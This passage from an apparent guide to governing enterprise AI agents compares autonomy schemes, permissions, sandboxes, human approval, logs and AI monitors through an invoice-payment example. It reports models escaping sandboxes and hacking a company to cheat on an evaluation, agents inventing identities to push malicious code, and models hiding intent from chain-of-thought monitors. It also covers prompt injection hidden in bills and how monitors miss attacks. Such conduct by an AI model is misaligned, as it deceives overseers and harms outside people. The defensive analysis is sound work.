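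The schemes differ on when record-keeping should begin. ARC lists audit logs in its lowest tier, whereas Reavis first calls for comprehensive logs at Level 3, although a company might well want a record of who approved what at Level 1. The schemes also introduce stopping mechanisms at different points. Reavis wants people to be able to pause or cancel a plan at Level 2 and adds an immediate kill switch at Level 4, while ARC includes a kill switch from Tier 2. Zheng and colleagues expect people to be able to interrupt an A3 agent. They say A4 and A5 need significantly stronger safeguards but do not list them.

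The highest levels of these schemes cover different kinds of agent. Reavis rules out Level 5 for companies today, while Zheng and colleagues allow A5 for an organisation prepared to accept responsibility for it. Shajari reserves A4 for agents that pass authority to other agents, and an A4 agent need not have broad freedom itself.

Reavis also suggests adjusting the safeguards to what the agent can do. For payments, he proposes approval of each transaction at Level 1, limits on batches at Level 2, and limits on amounts and suppliers at Level 3. He asks whether any AI system should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, but leaves each organisation to decide.

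*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four settings that a company can apply separately to each of an agent's skills. On "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out, and on "assist", a person approves each draft. On "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its actions, and on "full", it acts freely and people audit the results afterwards. A sales agent could be on "full" for judging which customers are promising and on "shadow" for drafting contract terms. The agent cannot change the file that contains the settings, and the company keeps every version of that file. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold require approval whatever the setting.

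Sampling catches far fewer errors than readers may expect from the word "check". If the manufacturer's clerk examined 5% of the invoice agent's 400 daily payments, she would look at 20 a day. If two of each day's payments were wrong, she would find one about every ten days.

### Controls with a number or a test

Few of these safeguards have numbers. Reavis suggests yearly reviews at Level 1 and weekly ones at Level 4, and gives a $1,000 limit on the expenses an agent may approve as an example of a Level 3 boundary. ARC has exact rules for choosing a tier, but its example controls have no pass marks. Zheng and colleagues rely on ExxonMobil's questionnaires to decide whether a risk is acceptable and tell other companies to use their own. In Shajari's example, orders of up to $20,000 need no approval and larger ones need one person's. His scheme also allows for approval by two people.

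Testing offers another way to make the steps exact. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires both the number of test scenarios and the pass mark to rise with autonomy. If level *j* is higher than level *i*, then

*|Sⱼ| > |Sᵢ|* and *θⱼ > θᵢ*

where *|S|* is the number of scenarios and *θ* is the pass mark. The engineers choose the actual figures. A company could therefore comply by moving from 100 scenarios to 101 and from a pass mark of 90% to 90.1%.

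The pass mark and the number of test invoices should rise together, because if only the pass mark rises, agents will pass mostly by luck. For the manufacturer to be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of payments will go wrong, the agent must process 598 test invoices without a mistake. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would do that only one time in twenty (0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing an error rate of 0.1% or less with the same confidence takes 2,995 invoices without a mistake.

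Safeguards also need testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 55 controls in six layers, including approval gates, limits on what an agent can use in one session and rollback of its changes. The deployer records how it has configured each control, who vouches for it, how they checked it and what they found. Documents alone are enough only for the lowest level of claim, and higher levels need detailed evidence from inspections, evaluations or tests. The deployer also has to test the layers together, because each catches different failures.

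Nobody has settled how to audit whether an agent runs at the autonomy level its deployer claims. Reavis lists the evidence this would require as an open question.

### When the evidence for a level lapses

An agent can qualify for its autonomy level when it starts work and later stop qualifying. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is no longer valid, for instance because it has expired, from evidence that is still valid but no longer applies because conditions have changed since the test.

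In one of his experiments, a trading agent ran at A3 and could place live orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. He then kept the agent's model, tools and instructions the same but moved the market into a state that the agent's tests had not covered, so the tests no longer supported the claim that it could trade safely alone. Its level fell to A1, its order limit fell to $1,000 and it lost access to live trading, which meant it could only propose orders for a simulated account. When the market returned to its earlier state, the agent regained its authority.

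An agent may also have approved orders waiting in a queue when its authority is reduced. Shajari therefore gives the agent's authority a version number, which increases whenever that authority is raised or lowered. A gateway in front of the broker rejects any order that carries an out-of-date number. Changes that don't affect authority don't change the number. For example, it stayed the same when he changed a dashboard's colour theme.

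How far the authority falls depends on the owner's policy. Another experiment applied two policies to the same evidence and the same change. The conservative policy put the agent at A1, with a $1,000 limit and no live trading, while the more tolerant one left it at A3, with a $5,000 limit and live trading. Two companies could therefore both apply the scheme correctly and give the same agent very different powers.

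The experiments used a simulated broker, and Shajari fed each change directly to the system. They show that the rules work once the system receives information about a change, but not that it would detect one in time, and the agent keeps its old authority until it does. Shajari tested the loss and recovery of authority, but not the delegation that sets A4 apart or whether an agent with a good record could gradually earn more authority.

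The same could happen to the invoice agent. Suppose the manufacturer tests it on domestic invoices and then buys a foreign subsidiary whose suppliers bill in other currencies. The test results still hold for domestic invoices, but they don't support letting the agent pay foreign ones unattended. A policy like Shajari's could let the agent keep paying domestic suppliers but only draft payments to foreign ones until a new test covers their invoices.

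Reavis considers a similar drop, from Level 3 to Level 1, during a security incident or when someone detects an anomaly. He thinks it could make agents safer but would complicate the scheme. ExxonMobil can move a system from A3 back to A2 without reassessing its capability. *The Agentic Company OS* leaves open how a skill's setting should change after good or bad results.

### Government guidance without numbered levels

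Singapore's government and six security agencies from five countries have published guidance that calls for more care as agents gain autonomy, but it doesn't define numbered levels.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations that build AI agents or use agents from other companies. The framework was launched on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA treats autonomy as one of several factors in an agent's risk, along with the range of actions the agent can take and whether people can reverse them.

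The framework covers four areas. An organisation should first choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data. It should define "significant checkpoints" where a person must approve the agent's action. For the invoice agent, a change in a supplier's bank details would be an obvious checkpoint. The organisation should also use technical controls, such as baseline tests and lists of permitted services, and train the agent's users.

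MDDI also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past. This is a problem for any scheme that rewards a good record with more autonomy. As the invoice agent goes longer without a mistake, the case for requiring fewer approvals gets stronger, but the clerk may also read the remaining requests less carefully. The framework's update of 20 May 2026 added advice on this bias and on systems with several agents, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

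The security agencies are more restrictive. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American co-authors, announced its release on 1 May. The agencies advise governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the task.

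Within those limits, the guidance recommends "graduated autonomy". An organisation starts an agent with little access and independence, evaluates it continuously, and expands or reduces its freedom according to the results. The advice on phased deployment does not specify how many failures should lead to a reduction, but it clearly prohibits some practices, such as letting agents change their own privileges.

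The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that several agents should agree on an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve one with high stakes. This is in some tension with the restriction to low-risk tasks, because an agent that does only such tasks should rarely face a high-stakes decision. The approvals may be meant as a second safeguard, since the agencies also want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own.

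One of their examples closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The activity log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

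### One agent under each scheme

Suppose the invoice agent pays known suppliers up to $4,000 without approval, and a clerk must approve larger bills and any bill with new bank details. The schemes rate this arrangement as follows.

| Scheme or guidance | Likely rating | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reavis | Level 3 | A review board, full logs, and enforced limits on amounts and suppliers |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 if the company can reverse or mitigate wrong payments, otherwise A4 | At A4, the agent must also have a capability rating of at least C4 |
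| ARC | Tier 3 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators |
| Shajari | A3, with approval for some payments | Less authority if the tests stop applying |
| IMDA | No numbered level | Limited access and human approval at significant checkpoints |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Probably not a low-risk task | Restrict the agent to matching invoices and drafting payments |

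An agent that follows a payment procedure written by people looks more like C3, which completes tasks that people define, than C4, which plans open-ended work from a goal. If it is C3, it cannot run at A4 under Zheng and colleagues' ceiling, and the company would have to either mitigate wrong payments, perhaps through an agreement with its bank to recall them, or have the clerk approve every payment.

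ARC's rating of a payment and purchasing agent depends on whether the deployer follows the rubric or the paper's worked example. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions and another 3 for access to third-party systems, such as a bank's. The worked example gives the agent a 1 on both and places it in Tier 2, even though a 1 for actions on the rubric means that an agent can only read or advise.

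The ratings diverge further if the manufacturer has the clerk approve every payment. The agent drops to Level 1 for Reavis, to A3 at most for Zheng and colleagues, and to A2 for Shajari, but it stays in ARC's Tier 3 because it still connects to the bank's systems. Under ARC, the manufacturer would therefore pay for the clerk's time without reducing its other duties.

If the manufacturer instead cuts off the agent's bank access and lets it draft payments overnight unsupervised, Shajari's scheme puts the agent at A1 because it can only propose payments. ARC still puts it in Tier 3, because a system that runs with no real-time oversight scores 3 for autonomy whatever it can do.

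## Limiting an agent's reach: permissions, sandboxes and human approval

When a clerk no longer approves every payment an invoice agent makes, the deployer has to decide in advance what the agent can do. Most of the methods for limiting an agent come from ordinary computer security, and they start from least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase records and send payments, but not to open payroll files or edit the list of suppliers.

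*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this rule to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Agents cannot reliably tell instructions from the material they read, so an attacker could hide a command in a log file or, for the invoice agent, in a bill. Training makes a model less likely to obey such a command but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse, so the limits have to be in software the agent cannot change. Podala Narasimha has not measured how many attacks the design would stop.

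### Permissions and tools

The simplest limit is a list of allowed tools. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, however capable its model is. But a list of names is too coarse when one tool can do both harmless and harmful things. In Kubernetes, the command that adds copies of a program during a busy hour can also cut the number of copies to zero, which shuts the program down. Podala Narasimha's design therefore sends every request through a gateway that checks the details as well as the tool's name. Kubernetes then checks some of the same limits again, in case an attacker gets around the gateway with stolen credentials.

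Safin and Balta call this kind of limit "tool fencing" when the tool itself enforces it. The invoice agent's payment tool could reject any payment over $4,000 or to an account that isn't on the supplier list. They also recommend "write staging", in which an agent's changes wait as drafts until someone commits them. For example, if the agent scheduled its payments for the next morning, the clerk could cancel them overnight.

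An agent's permissions should also depend on who is using it. Otherwise, an agent with its own access to the bank could make payments for a junior employee who isn't allowed to make them. Podala Narasimha proposes that each request carry the identities of both the agent and the person, and that the system allow only what both are permitted to do.

Shavit and colleagues would ban some actions outright, and give the control of weapons as a possible example. They warn that fixed restrictions may work less well as agents improve, because an agent could persuade someone else to take the forbidden action. For example, an invoice agent that cannot edit bank details could email a clerk and ask for the change. They recommend strong network controls so that the agent can reach the outside world only through monitored channels.

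### Network limits and sandboxes

Podala Narasimha's design blocks network connections by default, except to a few named destinations such as the gateway and the company that supplies the model. The reasoning is that serious harm usually requires an agent to read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and be able to send information out or change something, so removing any one of the three reduces the damage.

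The invoice agent has all three, since it reads outsiders' bills, sees account details and moves money. Its deployer could split the work between two agents. One would read the bills and pass on only supplier numbers, dates and amounts, and the other would make payments without seeing a bill's text. A dishonest supplier could still inflate an amount, but could no longer slip instructions to the agent that pays.

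A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent's actions can affect. It matters most when an agent writes and runs its own code. In Podala Narasimha's version, the sandbox contains no credentials, normally has no outside connection and lasts for a single session. A separate layer of system software stands between it and the host computer. The invoice agent could safely use a sandbox to run code that reads an oddly formatted spreadsheet. But a sandbox cannot make payments safe, because a payment takes effect only outside it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

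In 2023, Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and asked how anyone could test a sandbox without risking a real escape. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run such tests by putting one sandbox inside another. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes 18 test scenarios. Advanced models often escaped when the sandbox had configuration mistakes that are common in practice. The largest models also solved some harder scenarios, but none solved the hardest, which AISI estimated would take a security professional one to two hours. That limit is probably out of date, because the newest models can finish tasks that take an expert about a week.

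In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an escape outside such a benchmark. Two of its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The doubt about sandboxes was therefore justified, at least for that environment.

In other incidents that summer, agents had internet access without having to escape a sandbox. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had accidentally left a connection open in an evaluation meant to be offline. AISI staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project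 and invented identities to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default. Deployers should check which connections they have allowed as carefully as they check the sandbox.

### Time-outs and approval gates

A time-out stops an agent at intervals until a person reviews its work and authorises it again. Shavit and colleagues suggest time-outs for agents that might otherwise run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. If the invoice agent's payment permission expired every evening, a clerk would have to look at the day's totals before renewing it. If she were ill, payments would stop instead of continuing unsupervised.

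Podala Narasimha adds limits on an agent's total activity, such as a maximum number of changes or amount of spending. The invoice agent normally pays $800,000 a day, so a daily limit of $1 million would leave room for busy days and still limit the damage from a runaway error.

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. Shavit and colleagues recommend one for actions where even a small chance of error is unacceptable, such as a large, irreversible payment. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the agent at the same step, from an escalation, which happens when the agent judges that it needs help. They describe a public-sector system that sorts documents and emails them to the right office. Its designers left out the checkpoint once the sorting had become accurate enough, and now only uncertain cases go to an expert. Escalation saves more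 time but doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about, so large payments should have a checkpoint.

Each approval should cover one exact action. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the request and shows the approver who made it, why, its exact details and a preview of the result. It ties the approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the tool and those details. If either changes after approval, the code no longer matches and the gateway refuses the request. Without this check, an agent could get approval to pay a regular supplier $3,000 and use it to send $30,000 somewhere else.

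The approval also expires, because a decision that was correct when it was made can later be wrong. For example, a payment due on Monday would be a duplicate on Thursday if someone had paid the bill by hand in between. The gateway should cancel each approval after one use, since an exact repeat of the payment would produce the same code.

### Settings for each level and environment

As an agent's autonomy rises, fewer of its actions need human approval, so the other limits on it generally have to be stricter. The table shows one possible set of choices for the invoice agent, using Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels.

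| Limit | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment permission | None; the agent saves drafts | Bills on a list the clerk has discussed | Known suppliers up to $4,000; other bills with approval | Known suppliers up to $4,000 only |
| Tools | Those the clerk may use herself | A fixed list | A fixed list, with checks on payee and amount | The same checks, plus a daily spending limit |
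| Network | Company records | Company records and the bank | Purchase records and the bank | Purchase records and the bank's payment service |
| Sandbox for code | One per session | One per day | One per batch of invoices | One per invoice |
| Time-out | End of the clerk's session | One week | One day | Half a day, renewed by a manager |
| Approval gate | The clerk makes each payment | The clerk answers questions before payment | Large bills and new bank details | None; the clerk pays all other bills herself |

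When the agent moves from Level 4 to Level 5, it can no longer pay large bills because nobody is there to approve them.

The right setting also depends on where the agent works. Software companies usually have a development environment for trying things out, a staging environment for testing changes before release, and a production environment that serves customers. Podala Narasimha sets different rules for each.

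| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to a person | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

An agent investigating a fault in production could therefore read the logs and propose a repair on its own, but would need approval to restart a program. Podala Narasimha wants every tool that makes changes to have a counterpart that only proposes them, so that most repairs go through the company's usual review. The agent can read data anywhere without approval, but production logs may contain passwords or customers' details, so the design has tools remove these before the agent sees them.

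The paper also gives sample rules in code, which don't fully match the table. The gateway's rules allow direct changes in production with approval but have no rule allowing them in development, so the gateway would refuse them there. Podala Narasimha presents the code as an illustration, and a company that copied it would have to add the missing cases.

The manufacturer could use the same structure. In development, the agent would pay invented bills through a simulated bank, and in staging it would process last year's invoices. It would need approval only in production, because that is the only stage where it could lose money.

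### What approval costs

If the clerk takes two minutes to review a payment, instead of the three assumed earlier, 400 reviews a day take 800 minutes, or 13.3 hours. At the same $40 an hour, that costs about $533 a day.

Reviewing only bills above a dollar threshold removes most of this work. Suppose 40 of the day's bills are above $4,000 and average $11,000, while the other 360 average $1,000. Reviewing the 40 large bills takes 80 minutes and covers 55% of the money. But if errors are equally common in bills of every size, the review would include a tenth of the wrong payments. About 1.8 wrong payments a day, worth $1,800 in total, would go out without review.

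Whether that is acceptable again depends on how much misdirected money the company recovers. The threshold saves 12 hours of work a day, worth $480. If the company recovers 90% of the money, the unreviewed errors cost it $180 a day and the threshold is worthwhile. If it recovers nothing, those errors cost $1,800 a day, and reviewing every bill is cheaper as long as the clerk catches most of the errors.

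The company could also require approval for any new payee or changed bank details. Suppose this applies to 12 bills a day, four of which are already above the threshold.

| What the clerk reviews | Reviews a day | Time | What goes out without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bill | 400 | 13.3 hours | Nothing |
| Bills above $4,000 | 40 | 1.3 hours | Small errors and small frauds |
| Bills above $4,000 or with new bank details | 48 | 1.6 hours | Small errors involving familiar accounts |

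The extra 16 minutes protect against a common fraud in which someone impersonates a supplier and gives a new account number. They do little to prevent duplicate bills or wrong amounts, since that money goes to accounts the company already knows. A dishonest supplier could split a $12,000 bill into four of $3,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier.

Split bills cause harm that can't be seen in any single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes another such case, in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so someone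 who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

### Whether approval works

Hossain and colleagues tested how the design of a request affects people's decisions. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests, typically taking 16 seconds to decide. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full history approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. Another version, which arranged the same information around the action's overall consequence, lowered unsafe approvals to 24.2% and decision time to 33 seconds, although the further drop in unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

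At 16 seconds each, 400 approvals would take 1.8 hours instead of 13.3, but the clerk would probably miss many errors. She might miss a larger share than the volunteers did, because half of their requests were unsafe, while only two of her 400 payments are wrong.

An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to the clerk's situation. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the 5% rate, the clerk would catch no more wrong payments than if she carefully checked 20 random payments a day. Those checks would take only 40 minutes, but she would be making them after the money had left.

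The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than a clerk would. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with automated review. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with automation bias, because the testers had seen dozens of harmless requests before the dangerous one.

Asking users for approval less often may not help them catch an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions. Others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each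 type of action. They received 11 approval requests on average instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

Most of them had put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The groups' procedures differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say that fewer requests made people less careful. But the invoice agent's deployer shouldn't assume that a clerk with 48 reviews a day will examine each one closely.

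What people are asked to approve may matter more. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that people do read plans. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 48% said they generally read requests carefully, while 21% said they approve them by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

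Many users, especially experienced ones, turn off permission requests. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic reported that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

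*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. These figures come from programmers, who can usually change their own settings. The manufacturer can prevent its clerk from turning on automatic approval, but it can't make her read each request before she approves it.

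The manufacturer can test whether its clerk is checking the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals with serious errors, which the system blocks even if the approver accepts them. If the manufacturer planted one false invoice a day for a month and the clerk approved nearly all of them, the agent would in effect be running at Level 5. The manufacturer should then apply the Level 5 limits, including the ban on paying large bills, until its approvals improve.

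## Monitoring agents and keeping activity logs

A person who approves almost every request adds little protection, and a Level 5 agent has no approver. In either case, the deployer can use a monitor, an automated system that reviews the agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them. The deployer can also keep an activity log, a record of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs, for people to study afterwards.

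A deployer can monitor an agent without keeping logs, or keep logs without monitoring it. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a messaging app's moderation filter, which can delete a harmful message instantly without keeping a copy, and logging to a chat log, which keeps messages for later study. The difference matters to businesses that worry about their trade secrets. Some cloud companies promise certain customers not to log their use of a language model, but still check it for abuse as it happens. Such a promise can still allow brief storage. Google, for example, kept data for 72 hours under its version.

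A monitor has to decide immediately, while an investigator with a log can take weeks and knows the outcome. If a supplier sends the invoice agent a convincing bill for goods that never arrive, a monitor may have no reason to stop the payment. The log can still show which bill the agent relied on and what else it paid to the same account.

### What a monitor should flag

Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as limits on an agent's activities, tools and usage, or a ban on releasing sensitive information. It can also flag unusual behaviour. For the invoice agent, ordinary code can check many of the rules, such as whether the company has already paid a bill with the same number. A language model is more useful for questions that need some judgment, such as whether a bill for "consulting" fits a purchase order for steel.

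Chan and colleagues would also have a monitor flag actions that give an agent a lot of influence, even if the actions are harmless in themselves. These include making large transactions, using a lot of computing power, running many sub-agents and controlling many physical systems at once. A failure would do more damage in these cases, so the deployer could pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Chan and colleagues set no thresholds, but a deployer could start from the agent's normal behaviour. For example, an invoice agent that usually runs two sub-agents would trigger an alert if it started twenty.

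Some problems are visible only across many agents. One agent that raises a price may be doing nothing wrong, but a group whose prices rise together may be colluding. A server can handle one agent moving data quickly but may crash if thousands do it at once. Suppose the software firm behind the invoice agent has 300 customers, and 40 of their agents receive new bank details for the same supplier on one morning. Each customer sees only one routine change, but the firm could spot a likely fraud by comparing them. It would need to collect information from all its customers, which makes monitoring across agents the most intrusive kind.

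### What a log should hold

A log can include the user's instructions, the agent's tool use and the results, its written reasoning, and changes to its memory or underlying model. More detail helps an investigator, but it costs more to store and analyse and exposes more private information. The invoice agent's deployer could choose among three levels of detail.

| Detail | What the log holds | What an investigator can learn |
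|---|---|---|
| Summary | The number of payments and their total each day | Whether a day was unusual |
| Actions | The payee, amount, time and approver of each payment | Which payment was wrong and who approved it |
| Full | The bill's text, the tools' replies, the agent's reasoning and any changes to its memory | Whether the agent misread the bill, followed a hidden instruction or used a wrong purchase record |

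Chan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require the most detailed logs for agents in high-risk settings. The providers of an agent's tools can also log what the agent did with each tool, adding to the deployer's record of how the tool affected the agent. A provider's records, such as a bank's, would also help an investigator check the deployer's records if someone may have altered them.

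How long to keep a log depends on how long harm can stay hidden. A hiring agent's bias may become clear only after years of hires, so Chan and colleagues say some logs may have to outlast the agent. An investigator may also need to combine the logs of two agents if one continued the other's work. If the manufacturer gave a new invoice agent its predecessor's memory, a wrong account number could carry over, and only the older log would show where it came from.

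### Showing users what the agent did and why

Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent much less than requiring approval does, so it can cover many more actions. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A ledger therefore suits draft payments better than completed ones, unless the payments are held overnight and a clerk can still cancel them.

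Shavit and colleagues also recommend showing users the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A clerk who reads "the supplier has moved to a new bank, so I will update the account" might notice that something is wrong before any money is sent. Showing users what other systems sent the agent could also reveal an outsider's attempt to manipulate it.

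Many products offer less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. Ten provided detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. For many business products, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

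The main weakness of visible reasoning is that it may not reflect what caused an agent's action. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that models sometimes don't rely on their chains of thought, and that a model asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to invent an explanation. Later research supports the warning. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mention the hints they use less than 20% of the time, although they are more faithful than models without reasoning training.

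*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 openly available models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The paper also cites evidence that training a model only to reach correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought can still help catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Part of the reason, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that some tasks are so difficult that a model has to reason in writing to do them. The invoice agent could send money to the wrong account without writing anything revealing, but splitting payments over several weeks to avoid a limit would be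 harder without written reasoning.

Developers can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" during training led them to hide their intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. A deployer should therefore ask whether the developer penalised the model during training for what a monitor found in its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes extra training to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor.

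An investigator should treat an agent's recorded reasoning as a lead to check against the bill and the tools' outputs. If the agent wrote that a purchase order matched the bill, the investigator can compare the two.

### Using a second AI as the monitor

Agents can produce thousands of words for each action, far more than a person could read. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. This system could be a simple classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, or a language model that reasons about each case.

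One drawback of monitoring is its cost. If the same model reads everything the agent writes, the cost of running the system may double, and it rises further if the monitor also writes out its reasoning. Shavit and colleagues feared that companies competing on price would cut back on monitoring. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could still effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for cheating on coding tasks. But GPT-4o could read o3-mini's reasoning, and might do worse if that reasoning were missing or misleading.

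Cost now looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for some products. In August 2026 Anthropic said that the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode adds only a few tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) to each action, and it stopped charging users on several plans for those tokens. If the invoice agent's model costs five cents per bill, or $20 a day, even a monitor that doubled the cost would add only $20, compared with the $533 it costs for a clerk to review every payment.

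A harder problem is that the monitor may fail together with the agent. If both read a bill with a hidden instruction to ignore the payment limits, the instruction could mislead them both, and nobody would receive an alert. Anthropic's design reduces this risk by not showing the monitor what the agent's tools return, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. Under the same design, the invoice agent's monitor would not see the bill's text, so it could not notice that the agent had misread $1,300 as $13,000 unless it could compare the payment with the company's own purchase records.

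Even without an attack, a monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent if their models are similar. A deployer should therefore test the monitor on errors the agent has actually made. Made-up errors may be easier to spot than errors both models make, such as misreading a blurred scan.

### How well monitors work

Anthropic also ran its monitor on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its test of human approval. The monitor blocked 937 of them, or 89%, according to the developer site Hyrax, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. Unlike the testers, the monitor did no worse late in long sessions.

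The monitor's record on actions that go beyond a user's request is less clear. Anthropic's engineering team keeps an internal log of such incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a code project. The technology blog gu-log (2026) reports that the monitor missed 17% of 52 real examples and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first of the monitor's two stages, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the examples but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the full system misses more of the examples but raises fewer false alarms.

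The monitor did much worse in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a benchmark that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The monitor missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocked forbidden and permitted actions at almost the same rate, so its decisions were practically useless for telling them apart. Real work probably contains fewer close cases, but the result shows how much a monitor's catch rate depends on the test.

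OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents over tens of millions of runs. IT Brief Australia reports about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate tests, and no alerts at the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some they had not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed. The system checked actions only after the agents had taken them, so it could not have stopped a payment, for example.

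Suppose the invoice agent's monitor catches 80% of wrong payments and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. Of the two wrong payments each day, it catches an average of 1.6 and misses 0.4, so it misses about two in a five-day week. It also flags about 12 of the 398 correct payments each day. The table compares this monitor with ones that have the error rates from the coding tests. Those rates may not apply to invoices, but the comparison shows how much the clerk's work could vary.

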